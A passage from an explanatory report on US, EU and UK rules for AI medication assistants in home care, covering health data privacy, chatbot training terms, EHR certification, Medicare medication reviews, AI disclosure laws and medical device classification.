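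According to Pennic, the new rule also covers disclosures to social services and to home- and community-based services, which help people live at home. This could let the patient's doctor tell a meal-delivery service about her diabetes, although the service may not be subject to HIPAA. The 2021 proposal behind the rule included a new care-coordination exception to the minimum-necessary standard, according to Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. Agencies should check the final wording before they rely on that exception, because Fenwick was describing the proposal.

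### What applies to a consumer chatbot

HIPAA usually does not apply when a patient uploads a photo of her medication list to a chatbot that acts for her and not for a provider or insurer. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page for the original version of the feature, says that HIPAA "does not apply to consumer health products like ChatGPT Health". Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Axios in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that it is "up to each company" to set the rules for health data.

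The FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promises not to tell advertisers which medicines the patient takes and then tells them, it has deceived her. But a company can often avoid a deception claim by promising very little.

The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers many health apps outside HIPAA. The current version took effect on 29 July 2024, according to *ai therapy apps and your privacy* (Moen, 2026), a guide from an app maker. It applies to electronic health records that can draw information from more than one source and are managed mainly for the individual. A "breach" includes a disclosure the user did not authorise, so the rule can apply when a company shares data as well as when a hacker steals it. The company must tell the people affected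 within 60 days and, if there are 500 or more, notify the FTC at the same time.

A chatbot that combines records from several hospitals with data from a phone seems to fit this definition. The case is less clear for a general chatbot that receives one photograph of a medication list. Hooper Lundy says only that the rule "may" apply to these products.

### The GoodRx case

The FTC first enforced the breach rule in a case about medication data. GoodRx runs a website and app that offer discounts on prescription drugs, so it knows which medicines its users look up and buy. In February 2023 the FTC alleged that GoodRx had promised since at least 2017 not to share personal health information with advertisers, while sending it to Facebook, Google and other companies.

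According to the complaint, in August 2019 GoodRx compiled lists of users who had bought particular medicines, including drugs for heart disease and high blood pressure. It uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook, matched them to profiles there and showed those users health-related advertisements. The FTC also objected to a seal on the company's telehealth site that falsely suggested HIPAA compliance.

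GoodRx agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million but admitted no wrongdoing. The court order permanently prohibits it from sharing users' health data for advertising, and requires it to get users' express consent before sharing the data for other purposes. GoodRx must also ask the companies that received the data to delete it, limit how long it keeps such data itself, and run a privacy programme that outsiders assess.

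The penalty was about 0.2% of GoodRx's 2022 revenue of roughly $767 million. That would hardly deter a large company, but the ban on advertising uses probably mattered more. The FTC needed the breach rule to obtain the penalty, because it generally cannot obtain civil penalties for a first violation of the FTC Act's ban on deception. The case shows that the FTC can treat a company's deliberate sharing of a medication list as a breach, but it did so years after the sharing began.

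### State health data laws

Washington's My Health My Data Act protects consumer health data, which it defines to include the use or purchase of prescribed medication. A company needs a person's consent to collect more of this data than the requested service requires, and separate consent to share it. It needs a signed authorisation to sell the data. People can ask which outside companies received their data, withdraw consent and have the data deleted. They can also sue, which HIPAA does not let patients do.

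The act protects people who live in Washington and people whose health data a company collects there. It does not cover protected health information under HIPAA. Nevada has a similar law but does not let individuals sue under it. A patient's rights over an uploaded list can therefore depend on which state she lives in. A company may still find it simpler to offer everyone the same controls.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

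In January 2026, both companies began letting US consumers connect their medical records to their chatbots. Users must choose to connect their records and can disconnect them later. OpenAI has since changed its terms on training, according to its own pages.

| Product and date of terms | Connected records used for training? | Conversations about them used for training? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, January | No | No, if they took place in the separate Health space |
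| Health in ChatGPT, July | No | No, whatever setting the user had chosen |
| Health in ChatGPT, November | No | Possibly, depending on the user's setting |
| Claude, January | No | Not addressed separately, but Anthropic says it does not train models on users' health data |

When ChatGPT Health launched, OpenAI kept health conversations, files and memories separate from the rest of ChatGPT, and *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) presented that separation as a central protection. By July, the company had found that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside the separate space, and it let ChatGPT use connected records in any chat. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that conversations using those records would stay out of training "regardless of the model-training setting".

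That promise lasted less than four months. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, says the company may use conversations that refer to connected records, and content derived from them, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. If the patient asks, "Is my apixaban dose right now that my kidneys are worse?", OpenAI may train on her question and the reply, but not on the synced record. She can prevent this by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected information, but the default is now "Allow low-risk actions".

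The notice does not state whether the new terms cover conversations that people had under the July promise. In 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly loosening their privacy terms for data they already held could be unfair or deceptive. OpenAI could avoid that problem by applying the change only to new conversations or by asking users to agree to it.

Anthropic says in its launch post, "We do not use users' health data to train models." HealthEx, the company that connects patients' records to Claude, makes the same promise. According to Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026), HealthEx combines records from the patient's providers, and Claude retrieves only the parts relevant to each question. This limit resembles HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule, but it is the companies' design choice, not a legal duty under HIPAA.

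However, Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* allows the company to use health data "in an aggregated form" to develop, test and improve its services. That need not contradict the promise about training, because counting how many users ask about drug interactions is different from training a model on their questions. But the policy does not define "aggregated", so users cannot tell exactly which uses it allows.

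The invented patient uploaded a photograph instead of connecting her records, which could matter more than which company she chose. OpenAI's firm promise covers data synced from connected accounts, so her ordinary training setting would apply to the photograph. Anthropic makes its promise about "health data" in a passage about connected records, and it tells users they control whether their conversations help improve its models. With either product, she should check her training setting before uploading anything.

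If she disconnects a provider from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already in her conversations stays until she deletes those conversations. She may also need to delete memories that ChatGPT created from them.

### Records of substance-use treatment

One set of federal rules, 42 CFR Part 2, specifically protects records from federally assisted programmes that treat alcohol or drug problems. These programmes generally need the patient's written consent before sharing the records, even with another doctor for treatment. Exceptions include medical emergencies.

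In 2024, HHS relaxed the rules under the CARES Act, a 2020 law, and gave organisations until 16 February 2026 to comply and update their privacy notices, according to Mondaq's *Critical Deadline to Update Notices of Privacy Practices*. A patient can now sign a single consent for treatment, payment and health care operations. Providers and business associates that receive the records can then reshare them under HIPAA's rules, according to ICD10monitor's *Important HIPAA Changes You Should Know About*. The rules still strictly limit using the records against the patient in legal proceedings.

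A patient who does not consent may have a dangerous gap in her medication list. For example, methadone may appear in neither the dispensing record nor the doctor's EHR, because clinics that treat opioid addiction usually dispense it themselves. Buprenorphine, another treatment for opioid addiction, is more likely to appear if an ordinary pharmacy supplies it.

Suppose the invented patient also took methadone from a clinic and had not agreed to let it share her records. Because of her penicillin allergy label, a doctor might prescribe levofloxacin, an antibiotic that, like methadone, can disturb the heart's rhythm. The assistant would miss the most important interaction because it would check levofloxacin only against the medicines in its records.

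A safer design would remind the nurse on every patient's screen that the list may omit medicines from specialist clinics, and prompt her to ask about them in private. If the warning appeared only when a programme had withheld records, it would reveal that the patient had been in treatment.

### Is missing data worse than wider access?

Missing medication data can lead to injury within days, for example if nobody knows that a patient takes ibuprofen with apixaban. The harm from wider access is usually slower and harder to trace. An advertiser may infer her illnesses from her medicines, or a thief may use her records for fraud, and she cannot make the information secret again. Fear of exposure can also make records less complete, because a patient who expects her family or the police to learn about her methadone may not mention it to the nurse, or may avoid treatment.

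For most medicines, though, safety and privacy conflict less than they seem to. HIPAA already lets the patient's doctor, pharmacist and home-care agency share her full list for treatment. The ibuprofen is missing because nobody wrote it down, and weaker privacy rules would not fix that. Advertisers and vendors training products for other customers do not need her identifiable list to keep her safe. Strict limits on those uses would therefore reduce safety very little, while giving the nurse's assistant a complete list could prevent serious harm.

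Privacy can conflict with safety in substance-use records, because the consent rule can keep a nurse from seeing a relevant medicine. The single consent is a reasonable compromise because it makes sharing easier for patients who want it and leaves the decision with the patient, who would suffer from a disclosure. It works only if clinics explain, when they ask for consent, that withholding the records could hide a drug interaction.

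The patient may tell a consumer chatbot about the ibuprofen when she has told nobody else. She can add it to her profile in ChatGPT, but OpenAI says the product cannot change her provider's records, so the nurse will not see it. The patient may also share more than her question requires. She can learn that ibuprofen and apixaban can cause bleeding together by typing only the two drug names, but connecting her medical records could give the company years of test results and visit notes. Those records are useful when the answer depends on her kidney function or other medicines, and in that case her nurse or pharmacist should see the answer too.

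## What must US record software and home-care providers do?

A home health agency that takes part in Medicare must review every medicine its patients use, including those they buy themselves. The agency may use AI to prepare the review, but a registered nurse normally has to complete it. The rules for record software are looser and apply only to makers that seek federal certification. A deregulatory rule called HTI-5 will soon end those makers' duty to disclose how developers built and tested predictive AI tools.

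### Which software needs certification?

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs the certification programme. Certification is voluntary, but health care providers must use certified software to join Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Programs and some other schemes (Ropes & Gray, *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI*, 2023). More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

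Home health agencies are not part of the Promoting Interoperability Programs, so the invented patient's home-care agency may not keep her records in certified software, though her doctor probably does. An agency that buys an assistant should not assume the certification requirements apply to its own system.

### What certified software must do with medicines and allergies

One of the programme's 60 criteria covers drug-drug and drug-allergy checks. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software must automatically warn of any conflict with the patient's medication or allergy list before the order goes through.

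The criterion applies only when someone orders a medication. A nurse who adds ibuprofen to the medication list is not ordering it, so software could meet the criterion without warning her about the apixaban. An agency should test whether its software gives this warning before relying on it. Authorised users can also adjust the severity level of drug interaction warnings, which reduces trivial alerts but could hide an important one.

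A separate criterion for reconciliation requires the software to show medication, allergy and problem lists from at least two sources in a single view, with the source and date of each entry. The software updates the record only after the user has merged the lists into one, checked it and confirmed it. An LLM could suggest the merged list, but a person would still have to confirm it.

The decision support criterion deals with AI more directly. It covers "predictive" tools, which learn relationships from training data and use them to produce a prediction, recommendation or analysis. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that this definition does not depend on the tool's risk or intended use. An LLM that flags medicines for the nurse to question would probably meet the definition, but a checker that follows rules written by pharmacists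 would not, because it does not learn from training data.

Since January 2025, makers of certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. This set of attributes is often called a model card. Examples in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) include who funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. The makers must also manage each tool's risks.

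| Requirement | What HTI-5 proposed | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-drug and drug-allergy checks | No change | In force, with no end date |
| Reconciliation of medicines and allergies | Remove on 1 January 2027 | In force; makers should check ONC's final table for 2027 |
| Source attributes for predictive tools | Remove | In force until 28 December 2026 |
| Risk management for predictive tools | Remove | In force until 28 December 2026 |

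### What HTI-5 changes

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria and revising seven (*HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*). Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule removed only 14, revised seven and left 39 intact. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027, according to GAO.

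ONC proposed removing the reconciliation criterion, but never the drug-drug and drug-allergy checks. A maker planning for 2027 should check whether the criterion was removed in the table of final changes that accompanies ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule*. Even if it was, many products will probably keep the function, because their customers still have to reconcile medicines. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* similarly explains that the proposed removals in general narrow what ONC certifies, but that other regulations, contracts and customers may still require the same functions.

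The source attributes and the risk management duty do end. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC justified the change by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. A large majority of commenters opposed the change.

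ONC is probably right that a nurse on a home visit won't read 31 fields about a model's training. But some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the people who buy software and oversee its safety. The appeal to the FDA is also weak for a medication assistant, because a warning to a nurse can fall outside the definition of a medical device.

ONC's treatment of its privacy and security criteria makes the decision harder to defend. It had proposed removing all 13 but changed its mind after most commenters objected. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), reports that small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to negotiate such features into a contract. A small home-care agency is in the same position when it asks an AI vendor for test results. On AI, ONC said that it had seen no benefits that justified the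 cost and that the requirement affected relatively few developers.

The loss is smaller for home care, though, because many agencies would never have received a model card. According to ONC's guide to the criterion, *Decision Support Interventions*, the duty applied to predictive tools that a certified developer offered as part of its product, regardless of who built them. It did not apply to an assistant that an agency bought separately and ran alongside uncertified software.

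An agency can ask for the same information in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask again whenever the model changes. The invented patient's agency would benefit most from knowing which uses the vendor considers out of scope, whether the test data included people in their late seventies on several medicines, and how often the assistant left a medicine out.

The agency should also keep its own record of the warnings its nurses overrode and the drafts they corrected. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, shows why such records matter. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, but the approval rate rose to 84% after human clinical review. The public knows this only because Medicare kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained them through a lawsuit.

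### What an assistant can read

An assistant can use only the data that the other system sends. Certified software must be able to exchange a standard set of data, the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI). Version 3 has been the baseline since 1 January 2026, according to Drummond Group's *HTI-1 Final Rule*.

For medicines, version 3 includes the drug, its dose and unit, the reason for taking it, and whether a pharmacy has filled the prescription. For allergies, it includes the substance or drug class and the reaction, but not the severity or date, which NICE expects in a good allergy record. Certification tests what software can exchange, not what doctors enter, so the invented patient's entry of just "penicillin" would not breach the certification rules.

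Version 4 added an element for whether the patient takes the medicine as directed. This would be valuable to a home-care nurse, but certification does not require it.

Apps usually retrieve this data through an interface based on FHIR, the HL7 standard whose allergy entry appeared earlier. Most of these interfaces let an app read records but not change them. If the nurse's assistant records the ibuprofen, the doctor's list may not update, and someone may have to send the information separately. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it wants future requirements to "move beyond read-only interactions" and hopes to make room for newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects LLMs to outside data. If the assistant could write to records, it could add the ibuprofen to the doctor's list, but its mistakes could also spread to every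 provider who uses the list.

### When refusing access is illegal

Federal law prohibits information blocking, which means interfering with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information unless the law requires it or a recognised exception applies. The ban covers health care providers, developers of certified software, and the networks and exchanges that pass records between them. The exceptions include protecting privacy and security and preventing harm to patients.

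Suppose the home-care agency asks for the patient's medication list and kidney tests, and the company that makes her doctor's record software refuses because the agency uses a rival's AI assistant. The refusal would probably be information blocking unless an exception applied. Developers and networks can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Providers face reductions in certain Medicare payments, but HHS has so far set these only for hospitals, doctors and some groups of providers. The ban also applies to home health agencies, but they face no specific penalty of this kind.

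The law is less settled when software, rather than a person, reads the records. In *Real Time Medical Systems v. PointClickCare* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld a preliminary order that stopped a maker of nursing-home record software from blocking an analytics company's bots. The court thought the exceptions the maker relied on probably did not justify the blocking. The ruling is encouraging for makers of AI assistants, but it came early in a single dispute.

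HTI-5 could have settled the matter by defining "access" and "use" to include autonomous AI systems, as proposed in the version described by Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. ONC postponed its decision on the information blocking changes, so the existing rules still apply, and a software maker that blocks an AI agent can still argue that it is protecting its system. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software and had objected to some of the changes, welcomed the delay.

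### The medication review Medicare requires

To receive Medicare payments, a home health agency must meet Medicare's conditions of participation. One of these, 42 CFR 484.55, requires a comprehensive assessment of every patient. Under paragraph (c)(5), the assessment must include a review of all the medicines the patient is "currently using". That wording covers ibuprofen bought at a supermarket as well as prescribed apixaban, and under the federal guidance for inspectors, non-prescription medicines should be on the list.

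The review must look for possible adverse effects and drug reactions. The regulation names five kinds of problem, each of which could affect the invented patient:

- **Significant interactions:** ibuprofen taken with apixaban.
- **Significant side effects:** unusual bruising from apixaban, or low blood sugar from insulin.
- **Ineffective treatment:** high morning glucose readings despite the insulin.
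- **Duplicate treatment:** a cold remedy that also contains ibuprofen.
- **Not taking medicines as prescribed:** last week's evening apixaban still in the pill box.

A drug-interaction checker would help mainly with the first and fourth of these. The others depend on talking to the patient and looking around her home.

The agency must complete the assessment within five days of starting care. It must update the assessment in the last five days of every 60-day period, within 48 hours of the patient's return from most hospital stays of a day or more, and at discharge. When a doctor has ordered nursing care, a registered nurse must complete the initial assessment. A licensed practical nurse cannot, although the FDA counts both kinds of nurse as health care professionals who may receive a decision-support warning.

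These conditions do not apply to a company that supplies only paid companions and takes no Medicare money. State licensing law may still limit what its staff can do with medicines.

### What AI may prepare and what the nurse must do

The regulation does not mention AI. It makes the agency and its nurse responsible for an accurate assessment but does not specify which tools they must use, so the division below is an interpretation.

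| Step | What an AI system may prepare | What a qualified person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the lists | Collect the doctor's list, discharge papers and dispensing record, and mark the differences | Ask the patient what she takes and look at the packets |
| Find problems | Run interaction, duplicate and allergy checks, and draft a list of concerns | Judge which concerns matter and look for any the software missed |
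| Contact the doctor | Draft a message with the evidence attached | Make sure it reaches the doctor, who decides on any new order |
| Update the record | Draft the entries | Correct and confirm them |
| Give the patient her schedule | Draft it in plain language | Check it against the doctor's orders and explain it |

The evening before the visit, the assistant compares the patient's medication lists and finds apixaban, metformin and insulin on all of them. It flags that it has no recent kidney test and that the penicillin allergy entry describes no reaction. It should label the result a draft, because the nurse might see no differences between the lists and approve it without checking the medicines in the patient's cupboard.

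The nurse opens it and finds the ibuprofen. When she adds it to the list, a fixed-rule checker warns that it interacts with apixaban. She asks the patient how much she takes, how often and why, and whether she has noticed bleeding or black stools. Signs of serious bleeding would call for urgent medical help rather than a routine message. The nurse should also mention the ibuprofen when she asks for the kidney test, since it can impair kidney function.

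The nurse must tell the doctor promptly if the treatment plan may need to change. Medicare's standard home health dataset, OASIS, also records whether the agency reached a doctor about a significant medication problem and completed the recommended actions by midnight of the next calendar day. If an assistant left its draft from a Friday visit in a queue until Monday, the agency would miss the Saturday night deadline, which would count against it in Medicare's quality reporting.

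The assistant could suggest asking the doctor about other pain treatments. It should not tell the patient to stop apixaban to resolve the conflict, since stopping could cause a clot. The nurse cannot change the apixaban prescription on her own.

The penicillin entry is less urgent, and the medication review rule does not clearly cover it, because the patient isn't taking penicillin. But asking about it takes only a few minutes. The assistant can prompt the nurse to ask which penicillin the patient took, what happened, how soon after the dose it happened, whether she needed treatment, and whether she has taken a penicillin since. If she remembers only an upset stomach, the nurse can record that and ask the doctor to consider an allergy assessment. If she doesn't remember, the entry should say so. Neither the nurse nor the assistant should delete the allergy based on that conversation.

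Finally, the agency must give the patient written instructions listing each medicine, its dose and how often to take it. An LLM could write these in larger type and simpler words, or in another language. The nurse must then check every dose, because the patient will follow any error left in the instructions.

### Preventing discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including Medicare home health agencies. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and paper checklists. Since 2025, agencies must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

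A tool may still use such factors for good medical reasons. Age, weight and a kidney test determine whether some patients need a lower dose of apixaban, and the age threshold is 80. The invented patient is 78, so an assistant that ignored her age could miss a change she may need in two years. But older equations for estimating kidney function used race and gave higher results for Black patients, so an assistant that still used one could overlook a Black patient whose metformin dose had become too high.

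Removing the source attributes makes this rule harder to follow, because they included whether a tool used demographic data, which a home-care agency has to find out. ONC nevertheless cited the non-discrimination rule as a reason for removing them. The rule is still binding, but enforcement is uncertain. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a guide written by the law firm Jones Walker, says the current administration's priorities are unclear.

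### Voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits more than 22,000 health care organisations, issued guidance on responsible AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Chambers calls it the first formal guidance of its kind from a US accrediting body. The guidance recommends that organisations put someone in charge of AI, tell patients about its use where appropriate, protect their data, check tools for bias, train staff, monitor performance and report safety problems confidentially.

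This guidance is not law, and an agency does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it. The two organisations published more detailed playbooks in 2026, and the Joint Commission plans a voluntary AI certification. Chambers expects such standards to matter more in practice as federal regulation shrinks. That seems likely, because insurers and large customers may begin to ask for the certificate. For a small agency, the advice on monitoring is probably the most useful part, since from 28 December no certification rule will require the developer to do that monitoring.

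### When patients must know that AI is involved

Several states require providers to tell patients about AI, but they differ on when. California's AB 3030 applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice isn't required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message first, or if the message concerns only administrative matters such as appointments.

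AB 3030 uses a definition of "health facility" from a part of California law that covers hospitals and nursing homes, while home health agencies are licensed under a separate law. Read literally, AB 3030 would cover an AI message from a patient's doctor but perhaps not the same message from her home-care agency. An agency would be wise to include the notice anyway. Another California law, AB 489, bars AI tools from implying that they hold a health care licence, so an assistant that introduced itself as "your nurse" would risk violating it.

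The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in diagnosis or treatment. They must generally disclose this by the time they first provide the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The duty still applies if a nurse reviews the output, because it depends on whether AI is used in the patient's care.

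Suppose an LLM drafts a patient's medication schedule and a nurse corrects it before giving it to the patient. In California, her review would make the AB 3030 notice unnecessary even if the law covered her agency. In Texas, the agency should tell the patient about the AI. An agency that works in both states could tell every patient about the AI at the first visit and add a notice to any message that no clinician has reviewed.

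### Can the federal government override state AI laws?

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what his administration considers excessive state regulation of AI. The order set up a Department of Justice task force to challenge state laws in court. It also directed federal agencies to develop standards that might override those laws, and attached conditions to some federal funding.

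An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court decision. Chambers, updated on 5 August 2026, reported that state AI laws remained enforceable while the expected constitutional challenges proceeded. A provider should keep following the California and Texas laws unless a court blocks or Congress overrides them, and should check for new rulings before changing its notices.

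States are also revising their laws for their own reasons. Colorado has replaced its broad AI act, which would have required risk management and impact assessments, with a narrower law that focuses on disclosure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Elsewhere, legislation is increasing. The American Medical Association counted fourteen states that passed health AI laws in 2025, and legislators in about two dozen states introduced bills on clinical AI in 2026.

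## What do the European Union and the United Kingdom require?

In the European Union, software that checks an individual patient's medicines for conflicts is a medical device, even if only a nurse sees the warning. An independent body normally has to assess it before it goes on sale. Great Britain also treats this software as a medical device, but its older rules probably let the maker certify it without outside review. In England, NHS safety standards partly make up for this by requiring both the maker and the care provider to record how the software could harm someone.

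### The Snitem judgment

The EU position comes from a dispute over French rules for software that helps doctors prescribe. A 2014 decree required such software to have a national certificate from 1 January 2015. The conditions covered safety, but also matters such as displaying prices and prescribing by generic name. Snitem, a trade association for medical device companies, and Philips France asked France's highest administrative court to annul the decree. They argued that some of these programs were medical devices that already carried the CE mark, with which a maker declares that a product meets EU requirements, and that France could not require a further certificate.

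A French court asked the EU's Court of Justice when software counts as a medical device. In *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, usually known as *Snitem*, the Court held that software is a medical device if at least one of its functions uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses.

The judges applied two tests. The first was whether the maker intended the software for a specifically medical purpose, such as preventing or treating disease. Use in a hospital or doctor's surgery is not enough on its own. Software that automatically checks a patient's data against the drugs her doctor is considering, to look for dangers, has such a purpose. The second test was the software's effect on the body. The French court had wondered whether something that never touches a patient could be a device. The judges replied that an indirect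 effect was enough, since EU legislators had amended the definition in 2007 specifically to include software.

They also described software that is not a device, such as software that stores, collects or transmits data, names the generic version of a drug, or displays the contraindications that a drug's manufacturer lists in its instructions. A medication assistant that only shows the nurse the apixaban leaflet, with its warning about anti-inflammatories, is therefore not a device, but it becomes one if it matches the leaflet against this woman's medication list.

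The court ruled for the companies. Once a function has its CE mark, the maker can sell it throughout the EU without also getting a national certificate for it. If a product has several modules, only those with a medical purpose need the mark, and the maker has to identify where each module begins and ends.

In *Snitem*, the court interpreted a 1993 directive, which the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced in May 2021. The MDR still defines a device by its medical purpose and adds "prediction" and "prognosis" to the list of purposes, so the court's reasoning applies under it too.

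### Why the US result is different

The EU definition has no exclusion like the US one for software whose reasoning a health professional can review. In the United States, the nurse's warning about amoxicillin can fall outside device law if it cites a clear source and the nurse has enough time to read it. In the EU, meeting those conditions is good design but does not exempt the warning, so it could still need a CE mark.

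The EU approach suits LLMs better in one respect, because nobody has to decide whether a model's explanation lets the nurse check its reasoning. It also accounts for nurses who could check a warning but don't. However, even a simple checker with published rules and visible sources needs certification, which a small company may not be able to afford.

### Rule 11 and the risk classes

The MDR puts devices into four classes, from I (lowest risk) to III. Rule 11 classifies most software by what could happen if someone acted on its information:

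| Possible result of a decision based on the software | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible harm to health | III |
| Serious harm to health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less, if the information serves a decision about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The software does not inform such decisions or monitor the body's processes | I |

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) bases a program's class under Rule 11 on how serious the patient's condition is and how strongly the program's information influences the patient's care. Software that only informs a decision, such as a program that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor, is in class IIa even when the condition is critical. In a critical condition, software that drives the decision is in class IIb, and software that makes the diagnosis or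 delivers the treatment is in class III. This is less strict than a literal reading of Rule 11, which could put every allergy checker in class III because a missed penicillin allergy can kill.

On this scale, the warning to the nurse about ibuprofen and apixaban would probably be class IIa, or IIb if the maker presents it as something to act on. An app that tells the patient her insulin dose would probably be at least class IIb, because it does more than inform. The Medical Device Coordination Group has treated software that gives patients insulin advice as a device since the 2019 version of its guidance, whether the patient uses a pump, a pen or a syringe.

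The revised guidance came out on 17 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). The classifications above are based on a working draft from May 2025, so makers should check them against the published wording. The guidance is not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what Rule 11 means.

Under the draft, an EHR that merely replaces a paper file is not a device, but a module that flags interactions for patients with poor kidney function is. Retrieving a record by its label is "simple search" and falls outside the rules, but a search that uses language processing may be covered if it contributes to a medical purpose. A maker could describe an LLM summary as a way of displaying the record, but this is less convincing if the model picks out the entries that matter for bleeding risk.

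The draft gives no example of a plain reminder. An alarm that repeats the prescriber's schedule is probably not a medical device, but one of the draft's examples of a device is an app that tracks a patient's inhaler use and recommends changes to the next dose.

### The notified body and clinical evaluation

The maker of a class I device itself declares that the product meets the rules. A device in class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices. The notified body audits the maker's quality system, examines the technical file and returns for regular inspections. A certificate lasts up to five years.

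The file must include a clinical evaluation, in which the maker shows that evidence supports every medical claim. For software this comes down to three things. Take the ibuprofen warning:

- **The medical link.** Does taking ibuprofen with apixaban really increase bleeding? Published research can answer this.
- **Technical performance.** Does the software find both drugs in the records it will receive, including misspelt names and old letters?
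- **Clinical performance.** Do nurses who use it on patients like this woman get correct and useful warnings?

The maker of an LLM needs new evidence mainly for the second and third. It does not always have to run a clinical trial, but it can't rely on the literature about bleeding to show that its model reads a discharge letter correctly.

Makers can keep selling some older checkers without a certificate under the MDR until the end of 2028. This applies if the maker declared the product to be class I before May 2021 and the MDR now puts it in a higher class. The maker must also have applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and signed an agreement with one by 26 September 2024, and it must not significantly change the product's design or purpose. Adding an LLM would almost certainly be a significant change.

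### The AI Act's extra duties

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body. Under Rule 11, nearly every AI tool that checks medicines meets this condition. A traditional checker that only follows rules written by pharmacists is a medical device but probably not a high-risk AI system, because the act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out human-written rules. An LLM that does the same job is both a medical device and a high-risk AI system.

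For a high-risk assistant, the maker must:

- manage risks for as long as the product is in use;
- train and test it on data that suit its purpose and represent its users, who here include people in their late seventies on several medicines;
- have it keep automatic logs, so that an investigator can find out which records it read before it missed an allergy;
- tell the care provider how accurate it is and where it fails;
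- design it so that people can oversee it, override it and stay alert to automation bias;
- make it accurate, robust and secure against attack.

The care provider must also follow the maker's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. The maker can put the AI Act documents in the same file as its MDR documents, so that one notified body assesses both.

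The act does not require a new assessment for a later change if the maker described that change in its first assessment. This resembles the predetermined change control plan that the FDA authorised for UpDoc.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

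| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in the act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Council, which represents the member states, gives the same two new dates in a statement republished as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, legislators accepted that the technical standards and guidance companies need were not ready.

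In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's annex, where most of the high-risk duties would not have applied to them directly. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this on 7 May 2026. They instead gave the Commission a power to limit duties that duplicate those in the device rules.

The omnibus also widened the legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could help a maker check whether its assistant misses allergies more often in one ethnic group than in another.

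The delay matters less for a medication assistant than for most AI, because the MDR already requires risk management and clinical evidence. The main requirements missing until 2028 are the specific duties on training data and logs. Products already on sale by then stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, so a care provider that buys an assistant in 2027 should ask for its contract to include the duties on training data and logs. A separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, has applied since 2 August 2026.

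### Could the device rules become looser?

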